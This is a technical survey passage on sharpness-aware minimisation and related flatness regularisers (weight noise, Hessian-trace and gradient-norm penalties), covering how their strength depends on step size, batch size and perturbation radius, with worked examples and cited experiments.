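Across six datasets with five seeds each, and at two gradients per step, two-sided noise ended with a Hessian trace 10 to 43 per cent lower than SAM's and test accuracy 0.6 to 2.0 points higher. On Caltech-256, however, SGD reached 80.0 per cent test accuracy and two-sided noise 78.1, although the noise gave the lower trace.

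Adding noise to all the weights at once also makes the variance explode as the network gets wider, as Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022) showed in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*. Adding noise to one randomly chosen layer at a time avoids this and still gives an explicit penalty.

### The bias an explicit penalty puts on the minimum

On the two-parameter loss, the Hessian trace is u² + v² everywhere, not only at the minima, so the penalty (μ/2)Tr(H) is the ℓ2 penalty from the Background with μ in place of γ. Weight noise gives the same objective exactly, with μ = σ² and an added constant ½σ⁴.

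As before, the weights are balanced at the solution, and their product uv is 1 − μ when μ < 1. When μ ≥ 1, both weights are zero because, as uv increases from zero, the penalty on balanced weights, μ|uv|, grows at least as fast as the loss falls.

| Strength μ | Product uv | Training loss | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flattest minimum) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
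| 1 or more | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The training loss at the solution is μ²/2 until μ is large enough that the weights collapse to zero. Any μ above zero shifts the solution away from (1, 1), because the gradient of the loss is zero there but the gradient of the trace is not. Shrinking both weights slightly therefore lowers the penalty in proportion to the move and raises the loss only in proportion to its square.

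The collapsed solution is not flat either, because the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues +1 and −1, which cancel in the trace. Ujváry and colleagues point out that, more generally, the trace can be zero or negative near saddle points, so a trace penalty may favour places that an optimiser should leave.

The trace and the sharpness λ_max are equal at every minimum of this loss, but penalising them leads to different solutions because the penalties move the solution off the curve of minima. For small μ, the penalty (μ/2)λ_max shifts the product uv further than the trace penalty does, to 1 − 1.5μ. λ_max has its lowest value, ½, at uv = ½, so for μ ≥ 1/3 the solution stays there and never collapses to zero.

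Orvieto and colleagues extend this calculation to larger models. For a network made of two weight matrices with no activation function, adding small noise to the weights is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of the matrices' product, which favours low-rank solutions. In a network that models one output as a difference of squared weights, it is equivalent to the lasso, the standard penalty for sparse solutions. Both penalties also shrink the fitted values towards zero.

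The same shift appears in real networks. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on the aircraft dataset, SGD fitted the training images perfectly, while training with two-sided noise reached only 95.8 per cent training accuracy but scored 2.5 points higher on the test images. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of lower curvature from the benefit of not fitting every label.

### Gradient penalties, and how SAM relates to them

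The squared gradient norm is zero at every minimum, so penalising it does not move the minima. The penalised loss is

L(w) + (γ/2)‖∇L(w)‖²

and the penalty's gradient is γH∇L, one Hessian-vector product. Small steps of ordinary gradient descent imply the same penalty with γ = η/2. An explicit γ can be much larger.

Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, compared two ways to compute the product. Double backpropagation differentiates through the gradient computation and is exact. The forward finite difference takes a second gradient a little way uphill:

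H∇L ≈ [∇L(w + ε∇L) − ∇L(w)] / ε

In a network with K layers, an ordinary gradient takes about 3K matrix multiplications. Adding the penalty by finite difference brings the total to about 6K, the same as two gradients, and double backpropagation brings it to about 9K, the same as three. On residual networks, the finite difference was more than twice as fast as double backpropagation in wall-clock time. It also uses less memory.

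In a search over γ and ε for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the forward difference gave a better network than the exact derivative it approximates, with a best test accuracy of 87.0 per cent against 86.3, averaged over five runs. It did best with ε around 0.1, which is far too large for an accurate derivative. The backward difference, which takes its second gradient downhill, reached 86.2 per cent.

The finite-difference update also explains the relation to SAM. Adding ∇L(w) to γ times the finite difference gives

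(1 − γ/ε)∇L(w) + (γ/ε)∇L(w + ε∇L)

When γ = ε, only the uphill gradient remains, and the update is SAM without normalisation. Setting both to ρ/‖∇L‖ at each step gives SAM itself. SAM is therefore a gradient penalty whose finite-difference step equals its strength.

To see what the large step adds, write ĝ for ∇L/‖∇L‖ and expand SAM's gradient in ρ:

∇L(w + ρĝ) = ∇L + ρHĝ + ½ρ²∇³L(ĝ, ĝ) + …

The term Hĝ is the gradient of ‖∇L‖, so to first order in ρ, SAM descends on L + ρ‖∇L‖. The next term is the gradient of the curvature ĝᵀHĝ with ĝ held fixed. When ĝ is the top eigenvector, this is the gradient of λ_max. A gradient-norm penalty computed exactly lacks this term. The backward difference includes it with the opposite sign and so pushes towards higher curvature, which may be why it did no better than the exact derivative.

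The missing term matters most near a minimum. On the two-parameter loss, gradient descent on L + ρ‖∇L‖ bounces across the curve of minima with the same amplitude as SAM, but the fraction by which each step shrinks the imbalance u² − v² is smaller than SAM's by about 2ηρ². With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the penalty's drift is 70 per cent of SAM's near (3, 1/3) and 19 per cent near the balanced point. This ratio tends to zero as η shrinks, because the penalised loss has the same value everywhere on the curve and the drift comes only from the finite steps.

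Luo and colleagues tested whether either term alone accounts for SAM's benefit. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SAM, with an explicit penalty ρ‖∇L‖, and with "Reverse-SAM", which computes the gradient at a point a distance ρ downhill. Reversing the direction flips the sign of the first-order term but not of the second-order term. Test accuracy was 95.5 per cent for SAM, 95.0 for the penalty and 94.4 for Reverse-SAM, against 94.8 for SGD in their main comparison. They conclude that both terms contribute.

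The reversed run is weaker evidence than it looks. On a one-parameter quadratic, Reverse-SAM stops at a distance ρ from the minimum, because from there it evaluates the gradient exactly at the minimum, where the gradient is zero. It then neither bounces nor drifts, so its poor result does not contradict the theory that SAM's benefit comes from drifting along the minima. The gap between SAM and the explicit penalty is better evidence, though it is only half a point.

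### Targeting the largest eigenvalue

SAM's drift toward lower λ_max requires the gradient to align with the top eigenvector. In a six-layer convolutional network trained with SAM on CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues found that this alignment was poor throughout training and that SAM did not lower λ_max efficiently.

Eigen-SAM estimates the Hessian's top eigenvector by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian and rescales it to length one, so that the direction with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. Five rounds take as much compute as five to ten gradient evaluations, but the eigenvector changes slowly enough that one estimate can be used for 100 steps. At each step, Eigen-SAM takes the part of the estimate that is perpendicular to the gradient, scales it by a setting α, and adds it to SAM's uphill direction.

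On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, test accuracy was 74.6 per cent for SGD, 77.4 for SAM and 78.3 for Eigen-SAM, and the Eigen-SAM network had a smaller λ_max and a smaller trace. Re-estimating the eigenvector only every 1,000 steps kept most of the gain. Across the networks trained from scratch, Eigen-SAM added 0.2 to 0.9 points to SAM, usually less than SAM had added to SGD. More recently, *X-SAM* (Duan, Chen and Guan, 2026) instead corrects SAM's gradient itself, splitting it into parts along and perpendicular to the top eigenvector.

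The table compares costs, counting one ordinary gradient as 1.

| Method | What it lowers | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | The loss, plus its implicit penalties | 1 |
| One-sided weight noise | Trace, with a large random error | 1 |
| Two-sided weight noise | Trace | 2 |
| Trace penalty by second difference | Trace | 3 |
| Gradient penalty, finite difference | Gradient norm and some curvature | 2 |
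| Gradient penalty, double backpropagation | Gradient norm | About 3 |
| SAM | Gradient norm and curvature along the gradient | 2 |
| Eigen-SAM | As SAM, with more weight on λ_max | 2.05 to 2.1 |

For very small networks there is a way to avoid estimation altogether. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, start from a bound on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with D rows:

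λ_max ≤ mean + √(D − 1) × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation of the eigenvalues in this bound follow from Tr(H) and Tr(H²). The bound is used as a penalty, and its gradient has an exact formula for a network with one hidden layer and cross-entropy loss. The formula sums over all pairs of training examples, so the computation grows with the square of the dataset size.

Their test used two inputs, three hidden units and 50 training points. From 113 starting points that had led plain gradient descent to sharp minima, the penalty led to flatter minima than a trace penalty did, and to minima about as flat as those found by an adaptive variant of SAM. They applied every method for only the first 5,000 iterations and then minimised the loss alone. On the two-parameter loss, this kind of schedule removes the bias in the minimum. Once the trace penalty has brought the weights to u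 = v = √(1 − μ), gradient descent without the penalty takes them to (1, 1), the flattest point on the curve.

### The Gauss–Newton part and the remainder

For a network with outputs z, the Hessian splits into two parts:

H = Jᵀ(∇²_z ℓ)J + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ)∇²zₖ

with an average over training examples. Here J is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and ∇²_z ℓ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first term is the Gauss–Newton part, which appeared in the analysis of label noise. For the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues. The remainder contains the curvature of the network itself, weighted by the errors ∂ℓ/∂zₖ, and can have eigenvalues of either sign. Many analyses drop it because it vanishes at a perfect fit.

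On the two-parameter loss the output is uv, and the split is

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton part | (v², uv) | (uv, u²) |
| Remainder | (0, uv − 1) | (uv − 1, 0) |

The remainder has zeros on its diagonal, so it contributes nothing to the trace. This holds for any model whose outputs have zero second derivative with respect to each individual weight, and Orvieto and colleagues use it to simplify the penalty from weight noise. In a deep network with a smooth activation function, the diagonal is not zero.

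Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, tested whether the remainder affects training. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs and a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with five seeds for most experiments.

One set of experiments tested the penalty ρ‖∇L‖, using an exact Hessian-vector product, on networks with either ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, or GELU, a similar but smooth function. Without the penalty, both gave 76.8 per cent test accuracy on ImageNet. With it, accuracy rose for GELU as ρ increased to 0.1 but fell for ReLU over a similar range.

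They attribute this to the second derivative of the activation function, which affects the diagonal of the remainder. For ReLU, this derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it is undefined and software sets it to zero. To test the explanation, they changed only the second derivative that the software uses, which left the networks' outputs and ordinary gradients unchanged. Under the penalty, a ReLU with a smooth bump as its second derivative nearly matched GELU, and a GELU with its second derivative set to zero did about as badly as ReLU. This is strong evidence that the missing second derivative causes the harm.

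A ReLU network does have this curvature, concentrated at the corners. Suppose a loss has slope 1 to the left of zero and slope 2 to the right. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so an exact gradient penalty has no effect at x = −0.02. SAM with ρ = 0.05 takes its gradient at x = 0.03, across the corner, and gets a slope of 2 instead of 1. As Karakida and colleagues note, a finite difference averages the Hessian along the uphill step, including any corner the step crosses. In the ImageNet runs of Dauphin and colleagues, SAM worked as well with ReLU as with GELU, where it matched the gradient penalty, though these runs used only two seeds.

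The other set of experiments compared three penalties on curvature: weight noise, the full Hessian trace estimated by Hutchinson's method, and the trace of the Gauss–Newton part alone. For the last of these they used a convenient identity for the cross-entropy loss. If one draws the label ŷ at random from the network's own predicted probabilities, then

Tr(Gauss–Newton part) = E‖∇ℓ(ŷ)‖²

so the penalty is a squared gradient norm with sampled labels. By the count of Karakida and colleagues, it costs nearly four gradients per step with double backpropagation, since the sampled label needs a backward pass of its own.

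The Gauss–Newton penalty raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points, while weight noise and a penalty on the full Hessian trace gave little improvement at any strength. Dauphin and colleagues write the penalty from weight noise as σ²Tr(H), without the factor ½, so at equal σ² their trace penalty is twice as strong as the one the noise produces. They varied σ² over a range, so the missing factor does not explain why neither method helped much.

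They conclude that penalising the remainder does harm. The remainder describes how the network's features would change if different neurons became active, and they suggest that shrinking it discourages the network from learning new features. The gradient penalty and the Gauss–Newton penalty both use the remainder to choose a direction without trying to shrink it, though the Gauss–Newton update computes it with the sampled labels. The accuracy results fit this account but do not test it directly. A simpler possible explanation is that the remainder can be negative, so an optimiser can lower the full trace by making the remainder more negative without making the loss flatter.

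Either explanation applies only where the remainder has a nonzero trace. In a ReLU network the remainder's diagonal is zero, so the full trace and the Gauss–Newton trace are equal wherever the Hessian exists. Any difference between the two penalties in such a network must come from the randomness of the estimates, since each uses a single sample per step. Dauphin and colleagues tried two samples for the full trace and saw no change. This is evidence against randomness as the cause but does not rule it out, because a second sample only halves the variance. The two-sided noise of Zhang and colleagues penalises the full trace, including the remainder, and improved accuracy once the largest source of randomness was removed. However, their networks were pretrained and may have had less need to learn new features than a ResNet-50 trained from random weights.

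## What sets the strength of each regulariser, and how it depends on the step size

The practitioner chooses the coefficient μ of a trace penalty, whereas the implicit penalties of SGD have coefficients set by η and b. Each update multiplies the gradients of both the loss and the penalty by η, so a smaller η slows both without changing their relative strength. We can therefore compare the methods by measuring progress in training time, the number of steps multiplied by η. On this scale, each method in the table approximately follows gradient flow on L + cQ, where Q is the quantity it penalises and c is its regularisation strength.

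| Method | Quantity Q | Strength c | What sets c | Effect of cutting η tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, small steps | ‖∇L‖² | η/4 | The step size | c is ten times smaller |
| SGD with label noise | About ¼Tr(H) | ησ²/b | Step size, batch size and label noise | c is ten times smaller |
| Gradient descent at the edge of stability | λ_max | ½σ²(t) | The training dynamics | The limit 2/η is ten times higher, and c is zero until the sharpness reaches it |
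| SAM, full batch | λ_max | ρ²/2, a drift of ηρ²/2 per step | The practitioner, through ρ | c is about the same |
| Trace penalty | Tr(H) | μ/2 | The practitioner, through μ | c is the same |

The σ² in the second row is the variance of the label noise. It is unrelated to σ²(t) in the third row, which is the variance of gradient descent's oscillation across the valley.

### What a smaller step size changes

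On the two-parameter loss ½(uv − 1)² with η = 0.02, label noise with σ = 0.5 and b = 1, SAM with ρ = 0.05, and a trace penalty with μ = 0.0025 all put the same coefficient, 0.00125, on the sharpness u² + v². The table gives the number of steps each method needs to halve the imbalance u² − v², starting near the minimum (2, ½).

| Method | Steps at η = 0.02 | Steps at η = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 6,900 | 690,000 |
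| SAM | 6,500 | 69,000 |
| Trace penalty | 6,900 | 69,000 |

SAM and the trace penalty need ten times as many steps at the smaller step size, which is the same training time (step size multiplied by number of steps). Label noise needs a hundred times as many steps, or ten times the training time. Plain gradient descent stays near (2, ½) at either step size.

Wen and colleagues draw a similar contrast between SAM and normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that every step has length η. Both methods bounce across the valley and drift towards flatter minima, but normalised gradient descent lowers the sharpness by an amount of order η² per step, and SAM by an amount of order ηρ². The reason is how far up the valley wall each method takes its gradient. Steps of length η land at a distance η/2 from the valley floor, on alternate sides. The sideways part of the gradient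 there is ½(η/2)²∇λ_max, and the whole gradient has length λ_max·η/2, so normalised gradient descent drifts at each step by

−(η²/4λ_max) ∇λ_max

SAM computes its gradient at least ρ away from the valley floor, however small the step size η is. Cutting η tenfold therefore reduces SAM's drift per step only tenfold, but reduces that of normalised gradient descent a hundredfold.

SAM's push per unit of training time is independent of the step size η only when ηλ_max is small. At larger step sizes, the parameters oscillate further from the valley floor, which strengthens the push. With ρ = 0.05, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 weakens the push by a factor of three near the minimum (3, 1/3) and by 17 per cent near the balanced minimum.

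The theorem of Wen and colleagues assumes a small ρ/η, so it also stops applying if η keeps falling while ρ stays fixed. Changing curvature adds an error of order ηρ² to each update of the gradient, and the assumption keeps this error much smaller than a term of order η²ρ. At ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.002, ρ/η is 25, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the gradient stays aligned with the top eigenvector. This problem does not arise for the two-parameter loss, which has only one curved direction.

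When a smaller step size weakens an implicit regulariser, changing another setting can sometimes restore its strength. For label noise, a tenfold smaller batch offsets a tenfold smaller η, because c depends on η/b. But the penalty on large eigenvalues still falls relative to that on small ones. In the regulariser that Damian, Ma and Lee derived, the derivative with respect to an eigenvalue h is 1/(1 − ηh/2) times what it would be under a pure trace penalty. For h = 15, this factor is 4 at η = 0.1 and 1.08 at η = 0.01. Reducing the step size and batch size together therefore leaves the penalty on small eigenvalues about the same and makes the penalty on large ones much weaker.

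An explicit penalty can also replace part of an implicit one. Gradient descent has an implicit penalty of 0.025‖∇L‖² at η = 0.1 and 0.0025‖∇L‖² at η = 0.01. Matching the larger step's penalty while training at 0.01 therefore requires an explicit penalty equal to the difference, 0.0225‖∇L‖². An explicit term meant to imitate SGD instead of full-batch descent must penalise the mini-batch gradients.

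This match is good only in directions of low curvature. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) derive the exact correction for a quadratic with curvature S. Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS at each step, so a smooth curve through its iterates decays at the rate −ln(1 − ηS)/η per unit of training time. The modified loss keeps only the first two terms of this rate's expansion in η, S + ½ηS². For S = 2, the run at η = 0.1 decays at a rate of 2.23, and the run at η = 0.01 with the added penalty decays at 2.20. For S = 9, the rates are 23.0 and 13.5. Above S = 10, the iterates at η = 0.1 change sign at every step, and no first-order differential equation can follow them.

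Most training runs lower η over time, which weakens their implicit regularisation. Agarwala and Dauphin (2023), in *SAM operates far from home*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a schedule that took η from 0.3 towards zero. The largest Hessian eigenvalue rose substantially during training, while the product ηλ_max stayed fairly steady at first and fell late in the schedule. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses the schedule to control flatness. Larger step sizes and a shorter annealing period, during which η falls, improved the trade-off between what a pretrained model learns in fine-tuning and what it forgets, with benefits similar to SAM's.

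### Fixed penalties and self-adjusting limits

At the edge of stability, the training dynamics set the strength of the implicit regularisation. Suppose descent on the loss raises the sharpness at a rate α and a penalty cλ_max lowers it at a rate cβ, with α and β as in the cycle of oscillation and sharpening described earlier. If c is fixed, the sharpness rises when α exceeds cβ and falls when α is smaller. Gradient descent at the edge has c = α/β at every moment, which falls to zero if α does, so the sharpness stays at 2/η whether α is small or large.

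A coefficient that takes exactly the value needed to enforce a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier. Cohen, Damian and colleagues compare this to contact mechanics, where a wall exerts force on an object only while the object presses against it.

Regis and Chewi give a one-parameter case in which the oscillation adjusts itself. Take the loss

½Sx² − ¼Qx⁴

whose curvature falls with distance from the minimum at zero. Gradient descent bounces between x and −x for ever if a step changes x by exactly −2x, which requires

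x² = (S − 2/η)/Q

With S = 12, Q = 1 and η = 0.2, the limit is 10 and x² is 2. The bounce shrinks as η falls and vanishes at η = 1/6, where the limit reaches 12. Below that step size, gradient descent converges to the minimum and the limit has no effect.

A limit on sharpness and a penalty on it also act differently along the manifold of minima. On the two-parameter loss with η = 0.2, gradient descent can rest at any minimum with sharpness below 10, so the limit does not favour (1, 1) over (3, 1/3). The training loss can still reach exactly zero, as it can under any limit that some minimum satisfies. A trace penalty moves the parameters towards balanced weights from any starting point, however flat, and then holds them slightly off the curve of minima, at uv = 1 − μ, where the training loss is above zero.

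The effect of the limit is hard to test alone because the step size also sets the speed of training. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) separates these effects using the central flow. It runs the central flow for η = 0.1 and, at times 100, 300 and 500, branches off into ordinary gradient flow for 100 units of time. The two flows differ only in the self-adjusting sharpness penalty. On the branches, the network's tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network treats two examples as its weights change, matched the labels less well than on the central flow. The penalty therefore affects what the network learns as well as the curvature of the loss, at least in this experiment.

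### A joint stability limit for the radius and the step size

Because a practitioner can change ρ without touching η, SAM's strength looks independent of the step size. The stability limit shows that this is only partly true. On the quadratic ½λx², unnormalised SAM multiplies x by 1 − η(λ + ρλ²) at each step, so it converges only if

η(λ + ρλ²) < 2

With η = 0.15, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 13.3. Under Agarwala and Dauphin's condition, SAM with ρ = 0.05 is stable only up to 9.15. Cutting η tenfold raises the limit to 133 for gradient descent and 43 for SAM. When ρλ is much larger than 1, the SAM limit is about √(2/(ηρ)), so it depends less strongly on the step size than the gradient descent limit does.

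Agarwala and Dauphin rewrite the condition in terms of ηλ, which leaves the ratio ρ/η as the only other quantity in it. They first tested it on a model whose outputs are quadratic functions of its parameters. With η = 0.08 and ρ = 0.04, the largest eigenvalue settled at the predicted limit. With η = 0.003 and the same ρ, SAM did not lower the largest eigenvalues, and in some runs the final value was higher than without SAM.

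Keeping an explicit coefficient constant when η is cut does not ensure a constant effect if the quantity it multiplies can shrink to zero. This explains the failure at the small step size. The first-step effect of SAM in this model is proportional to ηρ, which is constant per unit of training time, but also to the squared error along the top direction. With small full-batch steps, that error shrinks faster than the error along any other direction, and most of SAM's effect disappears with it. At the larger step size, training is less regular and the top direction reaches the stability limit.

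The prediction also held for networks. In a fully connected network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with η = 0.004, gradient descent has a limit of 500, and SAM with ρ = 0.01 has one of 179. In both runs the largest eigenvalue levelled off near its limit. In the WideResNet, trained with mini-batches, η(λ_max + ρλ_max²) stayed close to 2, often slightly above it. When Agarwala and Dauphin switched SAM on or off after 2,500 steps, the largest eigenvalue quickly moved to the limit of the new algorithm. This is good evidence that SAM's control of curvature in these runs comes partly from instability, not only from a drift along the minima.

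The same condition applies to an explicit gradient penalty (γ/2)‖∇L‖², because on a quadratic its update is the same as that of unnormalised SAM with ρ = γ. The added penalty of 0.0225‖∇L‖² corresponds to γ = 0.045. At η = 0.01, this lowers the stability limit from 200 to 56, still far above gradient descent's limit of 20 at η = 0.1. Lowering it to 20 would take a γ ten times as large, 0.45. So no single γ reproduces both the gradient penalty and the stability limit of the larger step.

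### Normalised SAM and the gradient norm

For the usual, normalised SAM, replacing ρ with ρ/‖∇L‖ in the condition above and solving for λ gives the limit that Long and Bartlett (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability*, derived:

(‖∇L‖/2ρ) · (√(1 + 8ρ/(η‖∇L‖)) − 1)

On a quadratic approximation with no negative curvature, a SAM step always lowers the loss if the sharpness is below this limit. Above the limit, the step raises the loss if the gradient points along the top eigenvector. The limit falls as the gradient shrinks, as the table shows for ρ = 0.05.

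| Gradient norm | Limit at η = 0.1 | Limit at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Any, without SAM | 20 | 200 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 6.2 |

Long and Bartlett trained a fully connected network on MNIST, a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer on Shakespeare's text, once for each combination of η and ρ. The sharpness followed SAM's limit closely in the two image tasks, which used full-batch gradients, and roughly in the language task, which used mini-batches. On MNIST with ρ = 0.1, the sharpness was about a tenth of its value under gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, the sharpness under SAM reached its limit even at step sizes where the sharpness under gradient descent never reached 2/η.

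Agreement between the sharpness and SAM's limit late in training is weaker evidence than it appears. The limit equals a given sharpness λ when the gradient norm is ηρλ²/(2 − ηλ), which is exactly the gradient norm when SAM bounces steadily at a minimum of sharpness λ. The sharpness therefore matches the limit at any minimum where SAM bounces steadily, flat or sharp. Early training is more informative. On MNIST, SAM had already moved to regions of low curvature while the training error was still fairly high. The two-phase theory of Wen and colleagues, in which SAM first fits the data and then drifts along the minima, does not cover this early move.

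With mini-batches, noise tightens the limit further. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derive a bound for any minimum where mini-batch SAM is stable:

λ_max ≤ (bΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3)

where Γ is an upper bound on the expected norm of the full gradient. If Γ stays the same, a tenfold cut in η raises the bound by a factor of 4.6, and only a hundredfold increase in ρ would restore it. The proof assumes squared error, a network that is linear in its parameters near the minimum, and a full gradient much smaller than those of single examples. The bound can also be loose. For b = 128, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.1 and Γ = 1 it is 40, twice the limit for plain gradient descent.

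Deng and Pang trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, with 18 radii for each combination of two architectures, five batch sizes and five step sizes. In all 50 combinations, the largest eigenvalue tended to fall as ρ rose. This supports the direction of the effect but not the exponents in the formula. Across the pooled runs, they report a rank correlation of about +0.91 between test accuracy and (b/(2ρη²))^(1/3), so settings with a looser bound on sharpness tended to give higher accuracy. This is the opposite of what their argument implies, and they do not discuss it.

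The effect of a fixed radius varies with the gradient, so some recent methods vary the radius instead. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) adapts it at each step to changes in the local sharpness. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) chooses the radius to target a fixed rise in loss from the uphill step. To first order that rise is ρ‖∇L‖, so the radius ρ has to grow as the gradient shrinks. It can then become so large that training oscillates. Long and Bartlett's limit would suggest this, since a larger ρ and a smaller gradient both lower the limit. The method therefore caps the radius and reduces the target rise to zero over the final epochs.

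Deng and Pang adjust the radius ρ by comparing the actual rise in loss with the linear prediction, and increase it when the prediction becomes more accurate. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, ρ started at 0.1 and often reached 0.3 after epoch 145 of 200. The largest Hessian eigenvalue ended at 151, compared with 167 for a fixed radius and 291 for SGD. As at the edge of stability, the strength of the regulariser in these methods responds to training, but it does so through a hand-written rule.

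### How far the comparison with weight decay holds

Weight decay is a familiar regulariser whose strength can be set separately. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηγ in addition to the usual update. Under plain SGD, this is the same as adding the ℓ2 penalty (γ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. Adam would rescale the penalty's gradient along with the loss gradient, so decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights separately from the rescaled update.

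The trace penalty's coefficient stays at μ/2 at any step size, and SAM's stays at ρ²/2 as long as the steps are small. Weight decay likewise shrinks the weights at a rate γ per unit of training time, whatever the step size.

SAM affects stability much more than weight decay does at typical settings. Weight decay adds a constant γ to every curvature, so the stability condition becomes η(λ + γ) < 2. With η = 0.15 and a typical γ of 0.0005, the largest stable λ falls from 13.3333 to 13.3328. SAM instead adds ρλ², so ρ = 0.05 lowers the same limit by almost a third. A practitioner can usually change weight decay without making training unstable, but raising ρ can make a previously stable step size unstable.

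Even when ρ and η are fixed, SAM's regularising effect varies with the batch and the gradient, whereas weight decay depends only on the weights.

The effect of weight decay on flatness also depends partly on the step size. If normalisation layers make a network's output independent of the scale of its weights, halving the weights leaves the function unchanged but multiplies its curvature by four. Weight decay therefore keeps pushing the sharpness up towards 2/η, the stability limit set by the step size. Wen and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent with weight decay then lowers the largest Hessian eigenvalue, measured after rescaling the weights to unit length.

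## Choosing an explicit strength in practice

SAM's effect depends on the step size η, the batch and the size of the gradient, so no formula gives the right perturbation radius ρ in advance. Practitioners train several networks with different radii and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Each run takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, because SAM computes two gradients per step.

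### What the search costs

Foret and colleagues tried six radii (0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5) and held back a tenth of the training set to choose among them. They picked the step size and weight decay in a joint search before they applied SAM.

Suppose we tune SGD over five step sizes, then try six values of ρ for SAM at the best one. If an SGD run takes one unit of compute and a SAM run takes two, this takes 5 + 12 = 17 units. Searching all thirty pairs of η and ρ with SAM would take 60. The shorter search assumes that the best step size for SGD is also the best for SAM. The joint stability limit gives some reason to doubt this, since a larger ρ lowers the largest usable η.

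The best radius in the grid search varied twenty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.2, across similar small-image classification tasks. For a WideResNet it was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images but more classes. For a Shake-Shake network it was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on CIFAR-100, and for a PyramidNet it was 0.05 and 0.2. On house-number photographs it was 0.01.

A practitioner can skip the search and use the recommended default radius of 0.05, which usually gives part of the gain. For the PyramidNet on CIFAR-100 with basic data augmentation, test error was 19.7 per cent with SGD, 15.4 with the default radius and 14.6 with the tuned one. For an EfficientNet-B7 fine-tuned to recognise car models, the errors were 5.94, 5.57 and 5.18 per cent, so the default gave only about half of the improvement.

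Mislabelled data makes the choice much more delicate. Foret and colleagues tested a "bootstrapped" variant of SAM on CIFAR-10 images with some of the labels corrupted. The table gives the error on clean validation images. (The original heading is "accuracy", but the figures rise with the noise and can only be errors.)

| Radius ρ | 20% of labels wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 52.3 | 73.5 |
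| 0.02 | 12.8 | 48.9 | 73.1 |
| 0.05 | 11.6 | 47.1 | 21.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 56.1 |
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 23.3 | 77.1 |

At 60 per cent noise, halving the best radius raises the error from 8.7 to 47.1 per cent. At 80 per cent noise, the best radius is half as large, and doubling it raises the error by nearly as much. A coarser grid could have missed both of these radii.

Foret and colleagues gave SGD extra epochs, which made up for SAM's second gradient but not for trying six values of ρ. A fair comparison would count the compute used for both.

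### Network size and width

In *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained networks of up to ten sizes on each of eight tasks, from image recognition to an Atari game, and tuned ρ separately for each size. SAM did little better than the ordinary optimiser on the smallest networks, but its advantage and the best ρ both grew with the number of parameters. For seven sizes of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with η fixed at 0.1 and nine values of ρ tested from 0.001 to 1, the best ρ was 0.01 for the smallest network and 0.2 for the three largest.

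They suggest that a larger network needs a larger ρ to change each parameter by the same amount, because an uphill step of length ρ spread over d parameters changes each of them by about ρ/√d. The number of parameters in a ResNet grows roughly with the square of its number of filters, so by this rule ρ should be proportional to the number of filters. The best ρ grew twenty-fold from 4 filters to 64, close to the predicted sixteen-fold, but did not grow from 64 to 256. The rule explains the direction of the trend, but a search is still needed to choose ρ.

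The best ρ can differ even between networks with the same number of parameters. When Shin and colleagues pruned large networks to the parameter count of small ones, the best ρ on MNIST still depended on how they chose which connections to remove. Without weight decay or early stopping, SAM's advantage no longer grew with network size, so tuning ρ also involves tuning the other regularisers.

A more exact account comes from Haas, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *µP2*, who study what SAM does as the width n of the hidden layers goes to infinity. They start from µP, a scheme for setting initial weights and layer step sizes so that the best step size for a narrow network is also the best for a wide one. Under µP each output weight starts at a size of about 1/n. The reason a single radius fails is a matter of counting:

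1. The gradient with respect to the output weights has a length of about √n, and the gradient with respect to a hidden weight matrix has a length of about 1.
2. SAM divides the whole gradient by its length, so the output layer gets nearly all of ρ and a hidden layer gets about ρ/√n.
3. With ρ fixed, the uphill step changes the network's output by about ρ√n, and training becomes unstable as n grows.
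4. Shrinking ρ in proportion to 1/√n stops this, but the hidden layers then move by only about 1/n, which is negligible next to their weights.

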